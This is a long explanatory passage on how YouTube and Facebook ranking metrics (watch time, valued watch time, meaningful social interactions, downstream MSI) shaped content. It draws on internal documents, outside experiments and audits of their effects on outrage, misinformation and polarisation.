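The main source on internal dissent is *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, the Daily Herald's reprint of an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation. It is based on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them unnamed. Staff used the term "bad virality" for troubling videos that spread widely without breaking any rule.

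Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, is one of the few who spoke on the record. Before he left in 2016, he proposed a middle category for videos that came close to breaking the rules. YouTube would keep them on the site but stop recommending them. The head of policy rejected the proposal, but YouTube adopted much the same idea in January 2019.

Other employees who wanted to flag such videos, or track their popularity in a spreadsheet, were told not to rock the boat. In early 2018 someone grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical YouTube content category and found that it had about as much engagement as music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not remember seeing this analysis. In February 2018, after a video claiming that survivors of a school shooting were actors reached the trending page, policy staff suggested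 limiting that page's news to vetted sources. Managers refused. Bloomberg's source did not know why, but noted that YouTube was then trying to increase news viewing.

Lawyers also advised employees outside moderation not to look for questionable videos, according to a former executive, because knowing about them could weaken the company's legal position. Engineers who see only the metric during a review depend on others to report the problems it misses. If the executive's account is accurate, the advice discouraged employees from finding those problems.

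One refusal, by contrast, stopped a project that could have paid creators directly for outrage. For at least a year, engineers worked on Project Bean, a plan for YouTube to pay creators according to how many people watched them and for how long, even if their videos carried no ads. Sundar Pichai, who reviewed the plan from outside YouTube as the head of Google, rejected it in October 2017. Two people said he worried partly that it would make filter bubbles worse, meaning that people would see even more of what they already believed. Another said the plan made payment too complicated.

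A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent the previous two years working on solutions to its content problems. She listed more than 30 policy updates in 2018, changes to recommendations, and an increase to 10,000 people working on content across Google. YouTube declined to make executives available for interview. The investigation relies on people who were unhappy enough to talk, so it is better evidence that particular warnings existed than of how often managers listened to other warnings.

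### Satisfaction surveys and "quality watch time"

Goodrow's example of bad watch time is a night when he flicked through television channels, ended up watching *Under Siege 2*, and wished the next day that he had gone to bed. YouTube now surveys some users about videos they have watched and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars out of five. Most people never see or answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the available answers to predict how everyone else would rate the videos they watched. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

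The effect on ranking is easy to see with the earlier numbers. Say 70% of viewers would give the fight footage four or five stars, so its 0.32 expected minutes become about 0.22 valued minutes. A film like *Under Siege 2* might have a 10% chance of a click and hold people for 6 minutes, or 0.60 expected minutes, but if only 20% are glad they watched it, that leaves 0.12. The film wins on watch time and loses on valued watch time. (This assumes that happy and unhappy viewers watch for equally long.)

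In 2021 a creator asked whether it was better for someone to watch 2.5 minutes of a five-minute video or 3 minutes of a ten-minute one. By watch time alone, 3 minutes is better. Goodrow answered in Tubefilter (2021) that it depended on which video the viewer would find more satisfying, and that satisfaction came first "after responsibility".

YouTube has not been consistent about what it means by responsibility. At one point, its spokespeople told Bloomberg that a measure of "social responsibility" dated from late 2016 and used shares, likes and dislikes. At another, they said that a metric called "responsibility" had guided recommendations since 2017 and included surveys. At a third, they said that the 2016 change was meant to "focus on satisfaction". These may be descriptions of one system. The labels matter because viewers can report whether they enjoyed a video but are poorly placed to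 report whether it was true.

Bergen and Shaw report, for example, that Stanford researcher Becca Lewis looked at the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel whose critics accuse it of promoting white supremacy, and found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. The audience consisted largely of people who agreed. Groups can also push the numbers down, as they did in December 2018 when crowds of users disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest its policies. In 2021, Goodrow acknowledged that someone can be very satisfied with a video that YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat.

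Bergen and Shaw also reported two newer internal metrics. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. Both affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. As of April 2019, YouTube had not decided how to calculate quality watch time, and it declined to discuss either metric.

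### The demotion of borderline videos

To judge the quality of information in videos, YouTube hired outside evaluators, who follow published guidelines as Google's quality raters do for web pages. It also brought in experts, such as doctors for medical subjects. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful. YouTube uses their judgements to train models that it applies to every video on the site. Since January 2019, it has demoted videos rated "borderline", meaning that they come close to breaking its rules but don't break them.

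Unlike raters' grades in Search, these judgements feed into the ranking through a model. They lower a borderline video's ranking however much people watch or like it.

According to Goodrow, the change reduced US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to by 70%. He wrote that by 2021, consumption of borderline videos from recommendations was well below 1% of the total, and the goal was to get it below 0.5% of views. The policy applied in all of YouTube's markets by March 2021, according to a YouTube fact sheet.

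The claim is plausible, because demoting a category of videos should reduce how much people watch it. But it is hard to check, because YouTube did not publish its starting figure and uses its own evaluators and models to classify videos as borderline. If the same models are used for demotion and measurement, a harmful video they miss is neither demoted nor counted. Even 0.5% of views would amount to five million hours a day if they took up 0.5% of a billion hours of daily viewing.

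### What YouTube says it optimises now

YouTube's current *Recommendations* page describes the aim as giving people value through "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences". It lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and surveys among the inputs, along with a channel's reputation and the views of outside evaluators. Search Engine Journal quotes an interview in which Todd Beaupré of YouTube made a similar point, and notes that click rates and watch time still count. Goodrow has also named people coming back on another day as a sign of success.

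Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, doubts that YouTube puts satisfaction ahead of engagement. Outsiders can't check this by reading the code, as they partly can with X, because YouTube hasn't published its weights. YouTube says there is no fixed formula to publish.

In February 2026, Goodrow testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a young woman who blamed social media for damage to her mental health. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* quotes him as saying that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time". The plaintiff's lawyer questioned him about the billion-hour goal and showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority. The jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users, and the company appealed in July, according to Scripps News' *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction*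 (2026). The case also concerned features such as automatic playback, so the verdict wasn't about the ranking metric alone.

### Did recommendations radicalise viewers?

Critics say that a system built to prolong viewing learned to lead people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Some people do describe going through this. But someone who watches ten increasingly extreme videos may be following the recommendations or looking for such videos, and the viewing history can be the same in both cases. Goodrow made this argument in his podcast interview, saying that what people blame on the algorithm may be viewers' own behavior, with the algorithm mostly tracking it.

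*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, mostly before the borderline policy. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube, but "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics, grew steadily. The records also covered other websites, and people's political viewing on YouTube mostly matched what they read elsewhere. The study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos.

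*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen et al., 2023) combined a survey with browser data from 1,181 people in 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel. Viewing was heavily concentrated among a few people who had already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

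This result mostly favors YouTube, but it also makes the 70% figure less impressive, because that figure covers only recommendations from channels people don't subscribe to. In Chen and colleagues' data, the committed audience mostly arrived by other routes, and subscribing to a channel leads YouTube to recommend more of its videos.

Researchers can use automated accounts to separate the recommendation system's influence from the viewer's, because they choose the preferences each account simulates. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 such accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The recommendations matched each account's politics and did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed successive recommendations. However, the share from conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels increased,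 especially for accounts at the far right of the political scale. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closest to the right comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their bots first copied a real person's viewing history. Some then continued to watch what that person had watched, while others used a fixed rule to choose only from the recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan material. For the period after the 2019 changes, this is strong evidence that viewers' demand explains more of the partisan viewing than the recommendations do.

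It is less informative about 2012 to 2015, when YouTube was pursuing its billion-hour goal and had few of its later safeguards. Researchers can no longer test that system with bots. YouTube's own experiments from those years might help, but the company has published only isolated results.

These studies also don't measure the effect on what people make. The man with the mortgage had made misleading videos because views earned him money, and after the change to watch time, others had the same reason to make whatever held an audience. Goodrow's answer is that borderline videos don't do especially well. He wrote that far more videos claim the Earth is flat than claim it is round, but that on average they get far fewer views. A low average can still mean a large total audience when there are many videos. A thousand flat-Earth videos with 1,000 views each would have more total views than twenty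 round-Earth videos with 20,000 each. The low average also doesn't explain why people kept uploading flat-Earth videos.

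## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook gave its News Feed a new goal it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). MSI was a weighted count of likes, comments, shares and similar actions, with a long comment counting thirty times as much as a like. Facebook hoped the change would get people talking to friends and family again. By the end of the year, its own researchers were warning that the change rewarded anger.

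Facebook's records contain some direct testimony about how creators respond to a ranking change, which the YouTube studies couldn't show. Publishers and political parties told the company how they had altered their posts. Many of these records became public through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager whose lawyers gave them to the US Congress in 2021. Haugen, a critic of the company, selected them, and journalists often quote a memo without the data behind it.

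### Two reasons for the change

Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal Facebook documents, that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams never worked out why engagement fell, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was partly responsible.

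Ranking itself may also have discouraged people from posting. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation by an employee who argued that accepting another friend request has almost no downside when ranking hides dull posts, so people collect friends they hardly care about and share less that is personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, Facebook was using one ranking change to fix a side effect of earlier ones.

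In public, Facebook talked about well-being. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), posted the month before the launch, argued that health and happiness depend heavily on strong relationships. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses.

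Both reasons may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But MSI counted interactions, so a rise in it meant, almost by definition, that engagement was recovering. It didn't measure whether users felt better.

Facebook also knew before 2018 that comments and reshares could be misleading signs of interest. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) explained that a large number of both normally suggests a story is interesting, but that a hoax can get many too, even though people tell the company they don't want to see hoaxes.

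### A formula in just over a month

The News Feed team settled on the new goal in November 2017. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes an internal note of 21 December. According to the note, staff put together the first version in just over a month to have it ready by the end of the year. Its writers wondered how anyone could rigorously decide, in that time, how much weight to give a like relative to a comment.

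Researchers first surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries, asking what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who had responded than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The team also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From these it predicted how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. So the weights partly reflect how well an interaction encourages the person who receives it to post again, which was what Facebook needed in 2017. The team combined this evidence with a fair amount of judgement and arrived at these values for the first half of 2018:

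| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. A photo or video was enough to make a message or reshare significant. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values for likes, reactions, plain reshares and significant comments, but they list 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. They may have used another version of the scale.

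Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were. Members of the same group got 0.5 and strangers 0.3. If interaction $j$ has weight $w_j$ and closeness $c_j$, the total for a post is

$$\text{MSI} = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

A long comment earns 30 points whether it contains congratulations or insults. Leaving closeness aside, a photo of a new baby that gets 100 likes and 2 long comments would score 100 + 60 = 160. A post attacking a local politician that gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 15 long comments would score 20 + 50 + 450 = 520.

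The closeness multiplier puts the baby photo ahead only if friends (counted as 1) responded to it and total strangers argued over the politician. The politician post's score then drops to 156, just below the photo's. If the people arguing belong to the same group, it is still 260, and if they are friends, it stays at 520, both higher than the photo's score.

Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to CNN that the note mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. The note also seems to leave out people who see a post only because others are arguing in the comments.

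*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, distinguishes a company's overall goals from the metrics it uses to approve launches and from the predictions inside its ranking formula. Facebook used MSI for all three, as a goal for its product managers, as a core metric in experiments, and in ranking posts by the interactions it predicted. This overlap was risky because, if the definition of MSI overvalued quarrels, a ranking change that caused more quarrels would look like a success in the experiment used to test it.

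### What the launch tests could detect

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company ran three tests before the launch, each applying the new scale at a different strength to a subset of users. She said a "significant amount" of research went into MSI, and that it was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had already counted towards ranking. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies social media at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought the change needed to be tested in thousands of different ways because it rewired the whole network.

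More tests of the same type would probably not have helped much with the problem that followed, because an ordinary A/B test measures how readers react to the existing supply of posts, before publishers have any reason to change it. Suppose 1% of users get the new ranking, and it doubles the reach of a publisher's angriest posts among those users. The total reach of those posts rises by 1%, which nobody at the publisher would notice. After the full launch it rises by 100%, and the publisher has a good reason to write more of them.

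A holdout runs longer but has a similar weakness. Users who stay on the old formula still see posts from publishers who have adapted to the new one. Both groups see angrier posts, so the difference between them understates the change's effect.

### More comments, but no measurable gain in well-being

MSI worked by the company's usual standards. According to Metz, a research note from November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, with increases in daily users, revenue, time spent looking at News Feed, and likes and comments between users. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, but time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The two accounts of time spent conflict, unless people spent less time on Facebook overall but more time in News Feed. Neither article gives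 the size of the effects.

The gains also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. This variation is consistent with Zuckerman's observation that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than to keep up with friends. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits effectively.

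Facebook did check whether people felt better. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 users and compared those who had the new ranking with a six-month holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found no difference in general well-being. If each group had 50,000 people, the arithmetic from section 1 gives the smallest effect that such a survey could reliably detect:

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2/50{,}000} \approx 0.018 \text{ standard deviations}$$

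That is tiny, so the change can't have made the average user's well-being much better or worse within six months, apart from any effect that also reached the holdout group.

Other results were nearly as flat. In one holdout test, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Another large comparison found barely significant or insignificant effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to them. The last question measured the launch's stated purpose about as directly as a survey could.

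Hagey and Horwitz also report that many users surveyed repeatedly during the summer of 2018 felt their feeds had got worse. This is weaker evidence about MSI, because users may complain about their feeds for unrelated reasons and the article mentions no comparison group.

### Downstream MSI

Facebook's ranking included a prediction, called downstream MSI, of the comments and further shares a post would receive after a user shared it. A post could therefore rank high in the feed of someone unlikely to comment on it, because the ranking predicted many comments from people who would see it through later shares.

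A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let each viewer add $v$ points directly and reshare the post with probability $p$, and let each reshare reach $m$ new people who behave in the same way. The expected total from showing the post to one person is then

$$v + v(pm) + v(pm)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{1 - pm}$$

provided that $pm$ is less than 1. Say $v$ is 0.2 and each reshare reaches 50 people. If 1% of viewers reshare the post, the total is 0.4. If 1.8% do, it is 2.0. The second post is worth five times as much as the first, although each viewer adds the same number of points directly and is less than twice as likely to pass it on. (Real chains run out of new people, so the actual advantage would be smaller.)

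A holiday photo has a short chain of reshares because it mostly interests people who know the family. An accusation against a politician can travel further because it can matter just as much to a stranger. Facebook researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Sharing was also associated with low quality beyond Facebook, according to a number of participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The association was strongest for posts with long chains of reshares or high predicted downstream engagement.

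According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful, so favouring friends and family did some good. But by Hagey and Horwitz's account, the weight downstream MSI gave to reshares and comments outweighed that benefit. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

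The best internal evidence that the downstream MSI part of the formula did harm comes from tests of removing it. When Facebook reduced downstream MSI for political and health posts, false content spread less. Facebook made that change for those subjects in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if engagement suffered. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement of a later test, credits the change with "proven effects on misinformation" but doesn't give their size.

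### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were going viral and that this created an incentive to make more. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Under the launch weights, a share without text earned 5 points and a long enough comment earned 30. If all the shares and comments were of these kinds, the post would have scored 65,000 + 480,000 = 545,000 points before any adjustment for closeness, about the same as half a million likes. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

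BuzzFeed had a stake in the change, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. ABC News lost 12% and Breitbart 46%. Facebook had announced that publishers would lose reach, so these losses don't mean that the change had misfired. Peretti's more serious complaint was about which posts did well. When Facebook looked into it, a researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and then found the same pattern at 13 other publishers. This correlation doesn't show that the ranking caused the pattern, because alarming news can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Still, a publisher that chose stories for clicks would have tended to choose upsetting ones.

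In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

Some scepticism is reasonable, because blaming an algorithm is a convenient excuse for running attack posts. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, not a count of posts. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, measured insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and found a 43% increase over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before MSI existed,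 and the clashes could easily explain much of the rise.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook has an integrity team to deal with this. Facebook (2021) told US senators in written answers that it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased problematic content along with engagement.

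Stone was answering a broader claim than Facebook's researchers had made. They had argued that the change rewarded angrier posts and that publishers and political parties adapted to it. Outside researchers have since produced good evidence about how ranking affects what people see and whether it changes their opinions, but much less about how it affects what people write.

### Local Republican pages

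*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) examined the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local US parties. The study covered January 2016 to August 2021, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers used a changepoint model, which estimates when the pattern in a series of measurements changes. They found that Republican pages began to get far more comments, shares and reactions than Democratic ones near the end of 2018.

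In the first half of 2019, people shared local Republican parties' Facebook posts 1,684,586 times, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). That was twice the Democratic total, even though Democratic parties posted more often. Nothing similar happened on Twitter, so a general surge in Republican enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

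The timing is a problem, however, because Facebook launched MSI in January and the shift came in the autumn. The parties may have needed months to learn what worked, or Facebook may have adjusted the formula again. But the November midterm elections could also have affected the two parties' Facebook followers differently. Reuning said nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm, and the paper concludes only that an effect "seems possible".

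Republicans had expected the opposite. In June 2018 several party leaders met Facebook executives to complain about the changes, and Brad Parscale, a digital strategist for Donald Trump, saw them as a cover for limiting conservative videos. Both accounts could be right, because a formula can reduce the reach of a campaign's videos while increasing that of a county party whose followers like to argue. The paper counts interactions and doesn't measure how angry the posts were.

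### The 2020 election experiments

UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) explains that Facebook's parent company partnered with outside academics before the 2020 US election to study the platform's effects. The resulting experiments changed what consenting users saw, so they avoid the uncertainty about cause in the study of party pages.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers gave a random group of users a feed in reverse chronological order for three months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. This drop helps explain why companies keep their ranking algorithms. The users saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends on Facebook, but more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms.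 Princeton SPIA (2023) reports no significant changes in their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

A second experiment came closer to testing the mechanism that worried Facebook's data scientists. For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed every reshared post from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Removing reshares also reduced their knowledge of current events. Again, the researchers detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

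*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a third experiment, which cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of such changes below 0.05 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, 0.05 standard deviations is 1.25 points.

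These experiments are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics. They don't contradict what Facebook's researchers found about the posts. As the internal memos would lead one to expect, the chronological feed contained less incivility than the ranked one, and the feed without reshares contained less untrustworthy news.

One result seems to point the other way. Users saw about 70% more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed. The algorithm probably did reduce their exposure to it, because Facebook also demotes posts for poor quality. These demotions affected the comparison group and were unusually strong in autumn 2020. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, many of them to limit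 false claims about the election, and that in a separate dataset the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% at that time.

This allows a rough correction. The untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or equivalently about 70% higher in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or 78% of the chronological feed's, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

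The ordinary algorithm of 2020 also differed from the 2018 version. Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for political and health posts, and that autumn it planned to cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. The experiments therefore tested a formula that Facebook had partly repaired.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for each person, while hiding the page from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person had chosen to follow. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the same person rated both sets, differences in taste between users could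 not affect the result.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
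| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, and the figure for political tweets would be 77%. Readers preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to the ones the ranking selected. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so at least in politics, people's stated preferences differed from what held their attention.

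One remedy would be to ask readers what they want and rank by the answers, much as YouTube did with its surveys. The researchers simulated this by selecting the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, mainly because fewer came from the other side and they showed less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so there may have been no civil tweet from an opponent among them.

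The audit supports the claim that engagement ranking favours angry political posts, but Twitter's formula was not MSI and had been revised separately. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they reported their feelings right after reading each tweet. Such feelings may fade within an hour, which would fit the lack of lasting effects in the 2020 experiments.

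### The missing comparison

The largest gap between the internal findings and the outside experiments concerns how posts changed. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on individual users don't account for the possibility that ranking changes what people post. For example, a user whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts by people who had spent more than two years learning what Facebook rewarded.

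The Polish party's case illustrates how much an experiment could miss. Suppose its posts went from 50% negative to 80% negative, and the ranking slightly favours negative posts, so 85% of the party's posts that users see are negative. An experiment that switches some users to a chronological feed would compare 85% with 80% and find an effect of 5 percentage points. If the earlier feed showed negative posts in the same proportion as the party published them, the full change since 2017 would be about 35 points. The experiment would accurately measure the difference between the two feeds in 2020, but it would miss most of the change the parties were complaining about.

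Measuring that effect would require changing the ranking for a whole country or language community, leaving a similar one alone, and comparing what publishers and parties write in each. Facebook had a similar setup in late 2018, when it used a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. It chose those countries by how people there used the product, not at random, but comparing party posts before and after the change would still have tested the Polish and Spanish accounts better than a survey of readers or a two-week experiment.

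## Facebook: how fixes and product risks were reviewed after 2018

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had several fixes for the MSI formula ready. The departments that dealt with politicians and the press also had a say in whether a fix launched, so a good test result was not enough.

### "Eat Your Veggies"

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a vetting process that staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". It covered what Facebook called integrity changes, which aim to reduce harmful or misleading posts. Engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments all had to approve every significant integrity change to ranking. If they couldn't agree, the question went to Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said it came from a reasonable concern that overzealous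 engineers might let their politics influence the platform.

Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, was central to the review process. In the United States, Facebook had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even a neutral measure against clickbait headlines reduced conservatives' reach more. People who heard Kaplan discuss such proposals said this made it hard to persuade him to support them. Negative reviews from his team ended work on a system for classifying extremely partisan posts.

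The best-documented case is a 2017 proposal called Sparing Sharing. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, wanted to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts gives the ranking a hundred times as many signals as someone who does so on 15. The hyperactive users were far more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Kaplan and other executives reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example, but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%. If the effect is proportional, a 30% reduction in a post's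 reach would become a 6% reduction.

Uribe left Facebook within the year. He agreed that proposals like his affected American conservatives more, but said the opposite was true in other countries. If so, executives were judging a worldwide change largely by its effect on one country's politics.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He accused the Journal of picking out a couple of rejected initiatives and ignoring dozens of changes informed by the same research. He defended the vetting process as a response to valid criticism that technology companies didn't anticipate unintended uses of their products. He also wrote that Facebook had reduced divisive content "sometimes at the expense of revenues", but gave no amounts. The first measure on his list was the 2018 change to News Feed, which Facebook's researchers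 had been warning about for more than a year.

Rosen described the process as a check on new products in general, and an internal note partly supports him. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, which a departing Facebook employee posted in December 2020, says that all significant launches in News Feed and recommendations went through a review that included public policy staff. Changes meant to raise engagement were therefore reviewed too. But according to the employee, the reviewers often focused on how a launch would affect politicians and major news sources, which is a separate question from whether it would do harm.

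The note quotes a colleague's example from July 2020, when reviewers vetoed a set of changes to group recommendations because a drop in traffic might lead political figures to accuse Facebook of bias before the election. A Facebook researcher had reported in 2016 that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through the company's recommendation tools, but the note doesn't describe the vetoed changes, so they may have had little to do with such groups. One commenter objected to the whole argument and thought Facebook was already suppressing too much speech.

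### Downstream MSI: a fix that had to protect the metric

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using downstream MSI, its prediction of later comments and shares, for civic and health posts in order to reduce false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

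This condition was very hard to meet because MSI counts comments and reshares, so removing a bonus for posts that spread through long chains of reshares will probably lower MSI if it works at all. Whether the change met the condition therefore depended on how large a loss was "material". The published excerpts of the memo don't define the word, and they don't give the expected loss of MSI or the size of the reduction in false content.

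Limiting the change to civic and health posts also left a gap, because software has to recognise a post as civic before the rule applies. In the plan for its Big Levers experiment, Facebook's team for societal violence noted that the civic classifier missed many civic posts in many countries at risk of unrest. The team wanted to remove downstream MSI from all posts in those countries. It planned a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users split among three measures and 1% as a control group. Of the other two measures, one slowed posts that were spreading quickly and the other demoted posts two or more reshares away from the original. The team designed these measures for crises but planned to evaluate them partly on MSI and on sessions, the number of times people open the app.

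There was also a serious technical objection to cutting downstream predictions. The departing employee made it in a second note, which gives the value of a post as

$$V = \gamma_1(\text{upstream} + \gamma_2\,\text{downstream})$$

where "upstream" is what the viewer will do and "downstream" is what later viewers will do. An ordinary demotion lowers $\gamma_1$ for posts that a model considers bad. The disputed method lowers $\gamma_2$, which also penalises harmless posts that people happen to share widely. He argued that Facebook could show users less bad content for the same loss of engagement by targeting bad posts directly. That is right if the models can find the bad posts. The violence team wanted a blunter tool because in many countries they couldn't.

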